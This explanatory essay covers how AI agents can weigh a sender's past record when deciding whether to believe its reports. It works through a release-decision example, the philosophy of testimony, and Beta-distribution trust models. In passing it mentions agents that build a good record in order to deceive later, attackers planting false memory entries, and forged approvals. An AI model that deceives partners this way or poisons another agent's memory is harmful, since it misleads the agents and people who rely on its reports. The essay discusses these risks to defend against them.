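# Shared interaction history as a basis for trust between AI agents

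## What it means to trust a sender because of a shared history

Trust between AI agents is one agent's readiness to act on what another tells it without checking first. It matters wherever several agents share a task, because each works largely from the others' messages. An agent can base this trust on the sender's title, the word of third parties, the message itself, or its shared history with the sender. People faced the same choice long before AI agents did. In *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships*, Lewicki and Bunker list psychology, sociology, political science, economics, anthropology, history and sociobiology among the fields that have studied trust, and note that little has been done to combine their findings. How much a shared history should count between AI agents is a narrower question, and a single case can illustrate most of it.

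Suppose a software company uses a coordinating agent to decide whether to release a new version of its payment service tonight. Two other agents have examined the new version. One, labelled "senior reviewer", says the release is safe. The other has no label and says the release will fail because "the config we fixed on Tuesday" has gone back to its old value (a config is a file of settings that a program reads when it starts). Eight of the reviewer's last twenty messages to the coordinator turned out wrong, compared with two of the unlabelled agent's last twenty. The coordinator's experience therefore favours the unlabelled agent, even though the label favours the reviewer.

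The coordinator here is the *receiver*, and the other two agents are *senders*. A *report* is a sender's statement that something is true, such as a test result or a summary. A *reference* is a word or phrase the sender uses to identify something, such as "the config we fixed on Tuesday". An *interaction history* consists of the past exchanges between one sender and one receiver.

### How an agent comes to have a past

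All three agents in the case are *language-model agents*, programs in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages. A large language model takes in a text and produces a likely continuation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such models as stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from one call to the next. During a call, the only information specific to the task is the text in the *context window*, the limited stretch of text the model can attend to at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text about four characters long. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had a window of 128,000 tokens. An agent that works for several days accumulates far more than that in messages, tool outputs and notes.

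A larger context window helps only in part. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that it lets a model see more during a session, but doesn't store anything between sessions or pick out the relevant item from months of exchanges. Developers therefore add stored memory, which software searches and copies into the window when needed. *AgentMemBench* (2026) gives the usual division, borrowed from psychology: working memory is the live context window, episodic memory records past experiences, and semantic memory holds facts distilled from them. For the coordinator, tonight's two messages are working memory. An entry that the reviewer wrongly passed a release in March is episodic memory. A note that "the reviewer is weak on load tests" is semantic memory. The note takes up less room than the cases it summarizes, but anyone who later doubts it will want to see those cases.

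Many agents have no such store. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that developers usually build and test language-model agents to take a task, finish it and reset. Such an agent treats every sender as a stranger, however often the two have worked together. A designer therefore has to provide for a shared history between AI agents, and also decides what goes into it.

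The contents of a shared history vary between systems. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), a simulation of cooperating and defecting agents, the program keeps a separate file for each partner, even after the partner moves out of range. Each entry records the time of the encounter, what each side did and what the agent gained. The program pastes these entries into the prompt before each decision, with the latest encounter first. *DecArena* (2026), a test of large groups of agents that pass requests to one another, uses a log of who sent messages, which tools they asked for, where the agent forwarded the request, and what came back or went wrong. An agent that can see this log can stop sending the same request to a neighbour that never returns anything useful.

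Both are examples of an *own record*, meaning what the receiver has itself stored about its exchanges with a sender and how they turned out. A log of two hundred messages with no note of which proved true would make a sender familiar to the coordinator but wouldn't help it judge the next message. For that, the coordinator needs *outcome feedback*, information that arrives after a report and settles whether the report was correct. This feedback can be missing for some reports. The coordinator will soon learn which agent was right if it releases the new version tonight, but it may never find out if it holds the release back.

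### Why the receiver often cannot check for itself

Trust matters here mainly because the coordinator often can't check for itself. It may have no access to the machines where the tests ran, or no time before the release. An agent also gains little from delegating work if it then redoes all of it.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses test tasks in which an agent cannot tell from a message whether it is true. In the leading example, an agent must decide whether to pay a $100 expense claim. It cannot see the true approval status, only a message about it. The researchers write the tasks in pairs, with the same message true in one and false in the other. Everything the agent can see is the same in both, so it cannot tell them apart however carefully it reads. It can pay, decline, or take a safer step such as asking for verification.

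*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) treats relying on a partner, checking its work and assisting it as separate choices, each of which takes resources and affects later interactions. It also draws on a distinction from psychology between how a person sees a partner and whether they decide to depend on it. The person's view of the partner has three parts: ability (can it do this?), benevolence (does it mean well by me?) and integrity (does it keep to its principles?). A receiver can think highly of a sender on all three and still check its work if a mistake would do enough harm. Our coordinator, for example, might reasonably expect the unlabelled agent to be right and still spend two minutes opening the config.

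A receiver's own record of past dealings with a sender bears most directly on the sender's ability. *Reliability* here means the probability that a sender's report on a given kind of question is correct. It is defined for each kind of question because an agent may be excellent on test results and poor on network faults. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches reliability, so that about 80% of the reports a receiver trusts at 80% prove correct. A receiver that trusts too much lets errors through, while one that trusts too little wastes good information and runs unnecessary checks. The coordinator therefore needs to set the right level of trust for each sender.

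### What the receiver can go by

The coordinator's own record is one of four things it can use. A sender's *history-formed authority* is the weight a receiver gives the sender's word because of their interaction history. The unlabelled agent has considerable authority of this kind with the coordinator and none with an agent it has never met.

*Stated authority* is the weight claimed for a sender through a title, role, credential or description, such as "senior reviewer", regardless of the receiver's own experience. It takes a few words in a prompt and works immediately, which is useful when agents have no shared history. Its value as evidence depends on why the sender was given the label. If the company gave the title to the agent that made the fewest mistakes in last year's reviews, it summarizes someone else's experience with that agent. A title that a developer added to make the agent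 write more confidently is not evidence that the agent is reliable.

*Reputation* is what third parties report about their own dealings with the sender. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) discusses it alongside the memory an individual agent keeps of its own work and the memory a team shares. The argument for pooling is that one agent's traces may be too specific to its own tasks to help with new ones. But the receiver then has to trust observations from raters it does not know, some of whom may be lying, and judge how strong their evidence is. Relying on reputation may still be worthwhile when many independent raters agree.

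The receiver can also judge the message's content by whether it fits what the receiver already has, is coherent, and comes with evidence. The unlabelled agent names a particular setting that someone could open and read, while the reviewer gives only a verdict. This favours the unlabelled agent even before the receiver considers any history, but it isn't decisive, because a mistaken agent can be specific and a correct agent can be terse.

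These sources can be combined in practice. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lists provenance, attestation, behavioral history and peer reputation as separate inputs to a composite trust score for an agent. A governance authority computes and signs the score. Although behavioral history is one of the inputs, a coordinator that reads the score is relying on a third party, and its own forty exchanges with the two senders are separate evidence.

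### Being obeyed and being believed

The label "senior reviewer" easily blurs two kinds of authority, which *Authority* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) calls practical and theoretical. A theoretical authority's judgment is a reason to believe something, and the standard example is a doctor's diagnosis. A practical authority's directives are reasons to act.

Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive gives its subject a reason to obey, whatever its content, because the right source issued it in the right form. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that it also excludes some of the subject's own reasons from consideration. The exclusion has limits. A manager with authority over workplace duties can exclude an employee's opinion that another method would be quicker, but might lack the authority to exclude the objection that the task is dangerous.

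Suppose the company has given the senior reviewer the power to stop a release. If the reviewer orders a stop, the coordinator should stop, even though the reviewer is wrong in eight cases out of twenty. That power may be worth granting to a fallible agent because stopping does little harm. But "the release is safe" is a report. The reviewer's rank has no effect on the settings in the config file, so the coordinator should doubt the report as much as the reviewer's record warrants. The unlabelled agent has earned belief but has no authority to give orders. If it wrote "cancel the release", the coordinator would not have to obey, but should seriously consider the reasons behind the demand. A title can settle who may give orders without settling who is worth believing, though language models often rely on titles for both.

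Makers of agents have begun to write this separation into their rules. Anthropic's January 2026 guidance for its Claude models defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. When one instance of Claude directs others, it is their principal. It should judge what they send back as input and treat any instructions in it as information. Under these rules, the reviewer's power to stop a release would bind a coordinating Claude because the company, a principal, had granted that power. The guidance leaves Claude to judge whether the reviewer's reports are true.

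Cryptographic signatures do not guarantee that a claim is true either. Zhu and colleagues separate the agent that delivers a message, the parties entitled to approve an action, and the agent that carries the action out. In their expense example, payment may require valid signatures from two of three approvers. The signatures prove who approved, what they approved and when, but an attacker who controls two of the approvers can produce valid signatures for a false claim.

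### Believing a report and working out what it is about

Besides using its history to decide how much to believe a message, the coordinator needs that history to work out what the message refers to. Before it can believe or doubt that "the config we fixed on Tuesday" has gone back to its old value, it has to know which config that is. The company may have hundreds. Only an agent that took part in Tuesday's work, or has a record of it, can tell which one is meant.

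Linguists and psychologists use the term *common ground* for what sender and receiver both take to be established between them. It requires more than both remembering the same fact. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) reserves the term "shared knowledge" for what each party knows just as the other does. To establish common ground, one party must present something and the other must accept it. Both may then expect the result to hold when they next meet, unless a very long time has passed. People rely on this expectation constantly, but between agents it can fail overnight. If an engineer clears the coordinator's memory on Wednesday, the unlabelled agent will go on writing as though they still shared what was established on Tuesday.

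Some agreements hold only between the two partners who made them. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes the *conceptual pact*, an agreement between two partners that a certain expression means a certain object. Two people who sort abstract figures together may settle on "the ice skater" for one of them, and each may have to negotiate a new name with the next partner. *Private Etymology* (2026) proposes that an AI system store such agreements with their origins, so that it can tell whether one side only proposed an expression, both accepted it, or it was later disputed or dropped. The proposal concerns long relationships between people and AI systems, but two agents that have worked on the same code for a month have the same need.

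The coordinator can easily understand what a sender is referring to without trusting the sender, or the reverse. It may know exactly which file an unreliable agent means but disbelieve what the agent says about it. It may also be ready to believe a newcomer with an excellent reputation but have no idea what the newcomer is talking about. An error in one judgment can also affect the other. If the coordinator opens the wrong config, finds the value in order and marks the unlabelled agent's report as false, it has recorded its own misunderstanding as evidence that the agent is unreliable, and it will trust the agent's later reports less.

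### Three positions on history

The strong form of the thesis is that a sender with no history of interaction with the receiver deserves no more trust than any stranger who made the same statement. On this view, the coordinator should ignore the label and favour the unlabelled agent, which has been correct in eighteen of twenty reports. The view is harder to accept when a new agent arrives. That agent may have served a thousand other receivers without a mistake, yet the receiver must at first trust it no more than an agent that nobody has ever tried.

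The moderate form makes history one input among several. *AGTP-TRUST* builds this view into its composite score. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gives history a larger role, recommending that an agent estimate how far to trust each peer from their past interactions, as a separate step, before combining the peers' answers. Few people would object to the moderate form, but it leaves open how much weight history should get. Saying that both the title and the record count does not tell the coordinator what to do tonight, when they conflict, and a moderate who gives history almost no weight is hard to tell from someone who rejects it.

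According to the opposing view, only content and verified credentials should count, not shared history. NHI Management Group, an industry body concerned with the identities of software and machines, comes close to this position when it advises basing trust decisions on the specific transaction rather than on a model's general reputation. It asks for verifiable identity and explicit policy boundaries, but also for auditable relationships between the parties, which gives history a small role. There are decent reasons for discounting history. A sender can build up a good record in order to exploit it later. Stored memory decays and can be tampered with. Ding and colleagues describe old summaries that override fresh evidence because the search retrieves them more readily, and false entries that an attacker plants in one session and that take effect much later. An agent may also keep its name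 when the model behind it changes, so if the company replaces the unlabelled agent's model on Thursday, the coordinator's twenty observations concern the previous model.

However, the denial offers little help with tonight's release, because both senders have valid credentials and both messages are plausible. Its defender will say that the coordinator should check the config or hold the release, which is good advice when checking is easy. When checking is difficult or impossible, as with the expense claim whose true status the agent cannot see, the coordinator has to rely on something else, and the forty past reports provide evidence that the credentials and the two messages do not.

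## Philosophical arguments about believing what others say

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for any statement meant to inform, from a witness's evidence in court to a passer-by's answer about the time. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree people learn a great deal from it but disagree about how and when. *Reductionists* hold that a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, so that learning from others comes down to perception, memory and inference. *Anti-reductionists* hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. A history of dealings with the speaker can provide the evidence that reductionists require, while anti-reductionists think a hearer can do without it.

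### Hume and Reid

The reductionist position goes back to the eighteenth century. In *Of Miracles*, David Hume argues that we trust reports only because we have found that they usually match the facts, not because we can see any necessary connection between the two. Trust should therefore vary with experience, and a person known for lying has no authority with us. If a hundred cases support an expectation and fifty contradict it, we are left in doubt, but if only one contradicts it, we can be fairly confident.

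Hume's "experience" covers more than past dealings with one speaker, so it gives us some basis for judging what a complete stranger says. It includes what we have learned about people in general, such as that they feel shame when caught in a lie, and about warning signs, such as a witness hesitating or having a stake in the outcome.

Thomas Reid thought that trust comes before experience. Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) describes two natural tendencies that fit together. One is to speak the truth, which even great liars do a hundred times for every lie. The other, the "principle of credulity", is to believe what others tell us. Reid argues against Hume as follows:

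1. If trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they grow.
2. Trust is strongest in children, who have the least of both, and experience then limits it.
3. So trust does not come from reasoning and experience.

Reid's claim about children is only partly right. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) reviews experiments in which sixteen-month-old infants noticed when someone misused a familiar word, and three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before. Even if Reid were right about children, that would only explain where trust comes from. Hume could accept the explanation and still ask whether an adult's trust is justified.

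### Whether anyone can check enough

Later anti-reductionists put more weight on how little anyone can check. Nobody has tested more than a tiny fraction of the people they rely on for geography, medicine or their own date of birth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* files this objection under "insufficient inductive base". Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, sets out a version of it in order to attack it:

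1. People can and often do gain knowledge from testimony.
2. A hearer cannot, in general, get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So testimony gives knowledge only if hearers have a right to trust speakers without such confirmation.
4. So hearers have that right.

Elizabeth Fricker accepts that testimony gives knowledge, but she argues that a hearer can sometimes confirm that a speaker is trustworthy. She concedes that nobody could show most testimony to be true without relying on other testimony. But a hearer deciding whether to believe one speaker needs only evidence that this speaker is sincere and competent on this occasion, where "competent" means that if the speaker sincerely said this, it would be true. Knowing that most testimony is true wouldn't be enough, since something about the occasion might still make this statement doubtful.

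One way to get the evidence is to keep a track record of which past statements proved correct. Fricker regards this as legitimate, but she thinks it is better for the hearer to work out why the speaker made the statement, by considering what the speaker was in a position to know and what she wanted. Someone known for inaccuracy is still likely to be right about what she had for breakfast, and a generally reliable person may be wrong where her feelings are involved. When such an explanation conflicts with a record of past successes, Fricker thinks the hearer should go with the explanation. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which trusts the person who feeds it, on the basis of a perfect record, until the day that person kills it.

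Fricker admits that a hearer sometimes has no evidence about the speaker. Her answer does not cover these cases, and the two sides still disagree about whether the hearer may believe what the speaker says. The argument that hearers check too little is therefore weak for partners who deal with each other repeatedly and much stronger for strangers.

### The charge of gullibility

Against default trust, Fricker argues roughly this:

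1. False statements are common, through lying or honest error, especially on some subjects.
2. If a significant share of the things of some kind lack a feature, one should not infer that a particular thing has the feature merely because it is of that kind.
3. So a hearer should not infer that a statement is true merely because someone made it.

Anti-reductionists reply that the right to believe has limits. Under Tyler Burge's version, which Sperber and colleagues quote, a hearer may accept any intelligible statement presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Fricker asks whether the hearer has to look out for those reasons. If so, the hearer is already assessing the speaker, and the right saves her no work. If not, she will believe a liar because she never looked for signs of lying.

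C. A. J. Coady offers another defence, which builds on work by David Lewis and Donald Davidson. He argues that words could hardly have kept stable meanings unless people mostly used them to say true things, so a hearer can expect truth before checking anyone. Fricker replies that a language can survive a good deal of lying. Also, the hearer wants to know how often a particular speaker lies, and an argument about a whole community puts no limit on that.

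Fricker's proposal in *Against Gullibility* allows more default trust than the title suggests. A hearer may assume a speaker is sincere unless she notices signs of duplicity. She may also assume the speaker is competent about everyday matters, such as the speaker's own name or a familiar object in plain view. On harder subjects, she needs to know something about the speaker's abilities. Throughout the conversation, she must monitor the speaker, mostly unconsciously, so that she would notice any signs of untrustworthiness.

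The weak point in Fricker's account is the monitoring of speakers for signs of dishonesty. Fricker assumes that expert liars are few and that a speaker's manner very often betrays a lie. Michaelian (2010) argues from research on lie detection that this kind of monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. Sperber and colleagues read the research similarly, reporting that even trained observers find it hard to detect lies from behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. Fricker may still be right that a hearer needs evidence about the speaker, but the speaker's manner provides little of it. A record of checked statements does not depend on manner, which is a reason to rank it higher than Fricker does, at least for judging honesty.

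### Judging a record with borrowed beliefs

A different objection is aimed at track records themselves:

1. To score a speaker's past statements, a hearer compares them with what she already believes.
2. Nearly all of her beliefs depend partly on what other people have told her.
3. Beliefs that depend on testimony cannot give independent support to trust in testimony.
4. So no track record can give independent support to trust in a speaker.

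*Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) argues that even judging a carpet to be blue depends on other people, because it requires a language, and nobody learns a language without also picking up beliefs from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, anti-reductionists think reductionists mistakenly grant knowledge only to a person who has evaluated everything for herself, when most of what anyone knows depends on belonging to a community.

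Fricker agrees that we all began as children who trusted what we heard, and that nobody can now set aside everything they learned that way. But she thinks it is enough if the evidence about a speaker doesn't rest on that speaker's own word. If a colleague says the train leaves at nine, the printed timetable is a fair check even though it relies on other people's word, provided the colleague didn't write it.

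This seems the right answer, and it means that any record of past dealings requires the receiver to learn from a source other than the sender how the sender's reports turned out. Nobody can build such a record from nothing, because a receiver has to believe some things by default before it can check anything against them.

Diller points out that artificial intelligence researchers have built programs on a similar pattern, first in the 1960s and again from around 2000. One component takes in what others assert, and another tests the stored beliefs to remove false ones.

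### Lackey's middle position

Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) presents a view she calls dualism, which places requirements on both speaker and hearer. The speaker's statement must in fact be reliable, and the hearer must have some positive reason to accept it. That reason must make it rational to accept the statement, but it doesn't have to prove that the speaker is reliable.

In Lackey's best-known example, an alien drops what looks like a diary written in English, and a man finds it. Every entry is true, and he has no particular reason to doubt any of them. Lackey thinks he still shouldn't believe the diary, because he has no idea whether aliens write such things as records, fiction or jokes. She requires a listener to have some small reason to believe a speaker, which ordinary background knowledge usually supplies when the speaker is human.

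Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, finds that such hybrid views still suffer in various ways from the problems that prompted them. One difficulty for Lackey's view is how much reason a hearer needs to be justified in believing a speaker. If the requirement is low, a hearer with poor grounds counts as justified whenever the speaker is reliable. If it is high, the old worry that hearers check too little to be justified returns.

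None of these philosophers supports the strong form of the thesis. Hume and Fricker both allow evidence other than shared history, such as the speaker's character and circumstances. An anti-reductionist would add that the receiver may also believe, by default, third parties who vouch for a newcomer. Hume, Fricker and Lackey all fit the moderate form, and Hume gives past experience the most weight.

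Anti-reductionism gives a speaker's history the least weight, because it allows a hearer to believe someone without first knowing that they have a good record. A bad record is still a reason for doubt. The view also allows a hearer to believe speakers who have no verified credentials, so it doesn't support trusting only senders who have them.

### Checking the source and checking the content

Sperber and colleagues are more concerned with what hearers actually do. They claim that people guard against misinformation with a set of mental mechanisms they call *epistemic vigilance*. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we move among strangers without hesitation but keep track of where they are going and become more alert when someone behaves oddly. On their account, ordinary trust depends on this vigilance, which is the opposite of blind trust.

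Some of these mechanisms check the source's competence and goodwill, which can both vary with the topic, the audience and the circumstances. One might trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging people in this much detail takes effort, so hearers often rely on general impressions. In one experiment, participants rated people's trustworthiness from their faces, with no evidence of whether those people were accurate. Ratings made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second had a correlation of 0.73 with those made by other participants with no time limit.

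Other mechanisms check the content of a statement. To understand it, a hearer recalls related beliefs and so notices conflicts with them. Some conflicts are easy to resolve. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the hearer dismisses the claim. If Gil looks to be in his early twenties but says he is 29, the hearer corrects her guess. A conflict is harder to resolve when she is confident in both her own belief and the speaker. Suppose she is confident that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom she trusts, says he is only 22. Almost nobody qualifies as a doctor that young, so the hearer must either doubt Lucy or accept that Gil is not a doctor.

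Checking the content reveals the conflict, but to resolve it the hearer still needs to know how reliable Lucy has been. A shared history is most useful here. Fricker adds that the hearer should weigh how unlikely the surprising claim is against the estimate of Lucy's trustworthiness she had before hearing it. If she first lowers her opinion of Lucy because the claim is unlikely, she counts the same evidence twice.

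Some psychologists doubt that people are vigilant by default. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed first and corrected later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care about the answers. Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity mattered more, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

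Research on lie detection is a bigger problem for Sperber and colleagues' account. If hearers rarely catch liars, testimony may be reliable mainly because speakers are honest, as Reid thought, with vigilance adding little. Their answer is that speakers are honest partly because hearers are vigilant. Among people who deal with each other repeatedly, a lie that benefits the speaker now can damage their reputation and hurt them more later. But this works only if hearers eventually find out about the lie. Useful vigilance would then consist mostly of remembering whether past statements turned out to be true, and much less of watching for signs of lying.

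### Receivers with different histories

Two receivers can rightly believe the same report to different degrees. Hume gives the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The prince was wrong but "reasoned justly", because nothing in his experience resembled them. A listener from a cold country could have believed the same accounts at once. The prince's experience was of the weather, but Hume's reasoning also applies to experience of speakers, since he makes trust in a report depend on experience of such reports. Diller draws a similar conclusion from Reid, that people learn their reasons for doubt and don't all learn the same ones.

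Suppose one receiver has checked twenty of a sender's reports and found eighteen correct, while another has checked twenty different reports from the same sender and found nine correct. The first should trust the sender more than the second does, as long as neither knows what the other found. An anti-reductionist can agree, because only the second receiver has a serious reason to doubt the sender.

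If they pool their records, both have 27 correct reports out of 40, and the difference seems to vanish (probability models make this step exact). But each must take the other's results on trust, and may have good reason to give its own more weight. They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Sperber and colleagues warn that agreement among many people adds evidence only if they reached their views independently, and that reputations often spread among people with no direct experience of the person concerned.

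Even if the receivers trust each other fully and have no cases in common, they may still be right to trust the sender to different degrees. The sender may know one subject better than another, or be more honest with one audience. If the first receiver had always asked about test results and the second about network faults, the pooled figure of about 68% would be too low for one and too high for the other.

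## Probability models of how far to believe a sender

To work out from a record such as 27 correct reports out of 40 how far the next report should change its beliefs, a receiver can use probability theory, but it also needs assumptions about the sender. The simplest model assumes that the sender is honest but fallible and that its reliability stays the same from one report to the next. A sender that behaves well now in order to cheat later breaks these assumptions. The receiver does not know the sender's reliability, but it can assign a probability to each possible value and revise those probabilities whenever it learns whether a report was correct.

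### Counting correct reports

The usual tool is the *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how likely each reliability between 0 and 1 is. Its height at reliability x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1), where α and β are positive numbers that set the curve's shape. Beta(1,1) is a flat line, which suits a receiver with no idea how reliable the sender is. After each report, the receiver updates the curve using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. A sender with reliability x is correct with probability x, so a correct report multiplies the height at each x by x, which adds 1 to α. A wrong report multiplies the height by 1−x, which adds 1 to β. The receiver therefore has to store only two counts.

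Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used these counts to rate traders in online markets. After r correct reports and s wrong ones, starting from Beta(1,1), the mean of the distribution is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a mean of 8/10, or 0.8, slightly below the raw proportion of 0.875. The added counts matter most when the record is short. A single correct report gives a mean of 2/3, whereas the raw proportion would be 1.

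The mean is also the probability that the sender's next report will be correct, so it determines how far that report should shift the receiver's belief. Suppose a sender has been right nine times out of ten. The distribution is Beta(10,2), with a mean of 10/12, or 0.83, which is odds of 5 to 1. If the sender is equally likely to err whether the true answer is yes or no, it is five times as likely to report "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no, so the receiver should multiply its odds by 5 after a "yes". For a receiver that gave "yes" a probability of 0.40, or odds of 2 to 3, the report raises the odds to 10 to 3, a probability of 0.77. A "no" would have lowered the probability to 0.12.

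The coordinator can do the same tonight. Suppose one release in ten normally fails. The unlabelled agent, with 18 correct reports out of 20, has a Beta(19,3) distribution, and its warning multiplies the odds of failure by about 6.3. The senior reviewer, with 12 out of 20, has a Beta(13,9) distribution, and its reassurance divides the odds by about 1.4. If the two agents err independently, the odds of failure rise from 1:9 to about 1:2, a probability of 33%. The coordinator should still think the release more likely to work than not, even though the agent with the better record predicts failure, but a one-in-three chance of breaking a payment service is probably too high to accept.

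A receiver that starts from a Beta(1,1) prior gives a stranger a mean reliability of 0.5, so the stranger's first report does not change the receiver's beliefs. This is a strict form of reductionism. A receiver that followed Reid's principle of credulity would start with a higher mean, such as that of Beta(2,1), where a stranger's report doubles the odds that the claim is true.

### What a title is worth

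The model represents stated authority as starting counts. If the label "senior reviewer" is worth Beta(8,2), the receiver begins with a mean of 0.8, and the label carries as much weight as ten checked reports. Suppose the sender then gets two reports right and eight wrong. The distribution becomes Beta(10,10), with a mean of 0.5, so the sender's reports no longer change what the receiver believes. A receiver that had ignored the label would be at Beta(3,9), with a mean of 0.25, and would treat a "yes" from this sender as evidence for "no".

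If the label counts as m observations and the receiver has checked n reports, the receiver's own record has n/(n + m) of the weight. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses a small m in a related problem, deciding whether to start an agent before the agent it depends on has finished. Each type of link between two agents has a label with a starting probability that counts as two observations. For a link labelled 0.7, two successes raise the estimate to 0.85, a failure then lowers it to 0.68, and another success raises it to 0.73. After eight successes in nine attempts, the data have about 82% of the weight.

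The right m depends on how much agents with the same label differ. Beta(8,2) suits a company whose senior reviewers are right 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only two points, the label should carry about 400 counts, and the receiver's own experience with twenty reports should hardly change its estimate. A title given without regard to accuracy should add no extra counts. The model thus provides the weighting that the moderate position on history lacked. It also weakens the strong form of the thesis, because a stranger with an informative label deserves more trust than one without.

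Verified credentials need the same scrutiny. Wang and Singh point out in *Evidence-Based Trust* that a Verisign certificate shows a shopper that a website belongs to Amazon. It is not evidence that shopping there will go well, since Verisign did not issue it based on having bought anything there. Such a credential protects the receiver's record by confirming that the sender is the one it dealt with before, but it does not add to the counts of good and bad interactions.

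### How long a record has to be

Suppose a receiver wants to know whether a sender's reliability is 0.9 or 0.7 and initially thinks both equally likely. Each correct report favours 0.9 by 9 to 7, and each wrong one favours 0.7 by 3 to 1, so one wrong report cancels a little over four correct ones. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the receiver typically needs about 26 checked reports if the true reliability is 0.9 and about 20 if it is 0.7. (The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and the average report moves the log odds by 0.116 in the first case and 0.154 in the second.) Closer values take far more reports to distinguish, and telling 0.9 from 0.85 at the same odds takes around 275 if the true reliability is 0.9.

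By this measure, the coordinator's twenty reports from each agent are a short record. The unlabelled agent's 18 out of 20 favour a reliability of 0.9 over 0.7 by only about 10 to 1, while the reviewer's 12 out of 20 favour 0.7 over 0.9 by more than 300 to 1. The coordinator can therefore be much surer that the reviewer is not excellent than that the unlabelled agent is excellent.

The mean does not show this difference in sureness. Beta(10,2) and Beta(100,20) both have a mean of 0.83, so the sender's next report should shift the receiver's belief equally in both cases. But if that report proves wrong, the first mean drops to 0.77 and the second only to 0.826. Wang and Singh therefore measure *certainty* separately, as half the total area between the Beta curve and the flat line that represents no evidence. Certainty runs from 0, for no evidence, towards 1. It is 0.46 for five good outcomes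 out of ten and 0.70 for fifty out of a hundred.

Conflicting evidence lowers certainty on this measure. Four good outcomes and no bad ones give 0.54, while two of each give 0.29. An earlier formula by Jøsang depends only on the amount of evidence and gives 0.80 in both cases. A receiver can become less certain as its record grows, if several good outcomes follow ten bad ones. Certainty is most useful for deciding whether to gather more evidence about a sender, since a few more checks can change a short or mixed record substantially.

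### Separate records for separate tasks

The model combines two receivers' records by adding their counts. In the earlier example, two receivers each checked twenty reports from one sender and found 18 and 9 correct. Their separate means are 0.86 and 0.45, and the pooled mean is 0.67. But the model assumes the sender is equally reliable with both receivers, and if that were true, a gap this wide would arise only about six times in a thousand. The sender was probably doing different work for each of them, so they should keep their records separate.

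An agent should also discount the counts it gets from others by how much it trusts them. In an example from Wang and Singh, Ralph asks Alice and Bob about a service provider, Charlie. Alice has had eight good dealings with Charlie and two bad, and Bob has had one good and four bad. Ralph trusts Alice's word at 0.2 and Bob's at 0.9. After the discount, Alice's ten dealings count as about half a dealing, and Bob's five count as about four. Ralph therefore distrusts Charlie, even though nine of the fifteen dealings went well.

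A single receiver should likewise keep separate counts for separate kinds of question. In one scenario in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, a partner does two kinds of job and has an independent chance of being good at each, so its success at one is no evidence about the other. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes a system that stores a profile for each combination of agent and field, such as healthcare or finance. The system learns from past answers how the agent's stated confidence relates to the quality of its reasoning. If an agent keeps claiming 90% confidence for uneven work, the system marks its later claims down. However, a language model judges that quality, so its mistakes affect the profiles.

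Separate records for each kind of question fill slowly. A receiver that needs 26 reports to judge a sender on one kind of question needs 156 to judge it on six. A sensible compromise is to start the record for each new kind of question with a few counts from the sender's overall record, which the sender's results on that kind of question will soon outweigh.

### Forgetting old reports

A sender can also change, for instance when its developer updates it. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1, which multiplies the old counts each time a new result comes in. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) works through an example with a factor of 0.5. After five good outcomes in a row, the probability of the next outcome being good is 0.86 in the ordinary model and 0.75 in the model with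 forgetting. One bad outcome then lowers the probability to 0.75 in the ordinary model and to just under 0.5 in the model with forgetting.

Wang and Singh tested forgetting, which gives older ratings less weight, by predicting each new rating of five Amazon sellers from the earlier ones. Forgetting lowered the average error for all five sellers, in one case from 0.445 to 0.276 on a five-point scale.

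But forgetting also limits how much evidence a receiver can accumulate. With a factor of 0.9, the counts from checked reports cannot add up to more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Even if the sender is never wrong, the receiver's estimate cannot go past Beta(11,1), which has a mean of 0.92. The evidence can then favour a reliability of 0.9 over 0.7 by at most about 12 to 1, so the receiver never reaches the standard of 20 to 1, however long the two work together. A factor of 0.96 would raise the limit to 25 reports' worth of evidence.

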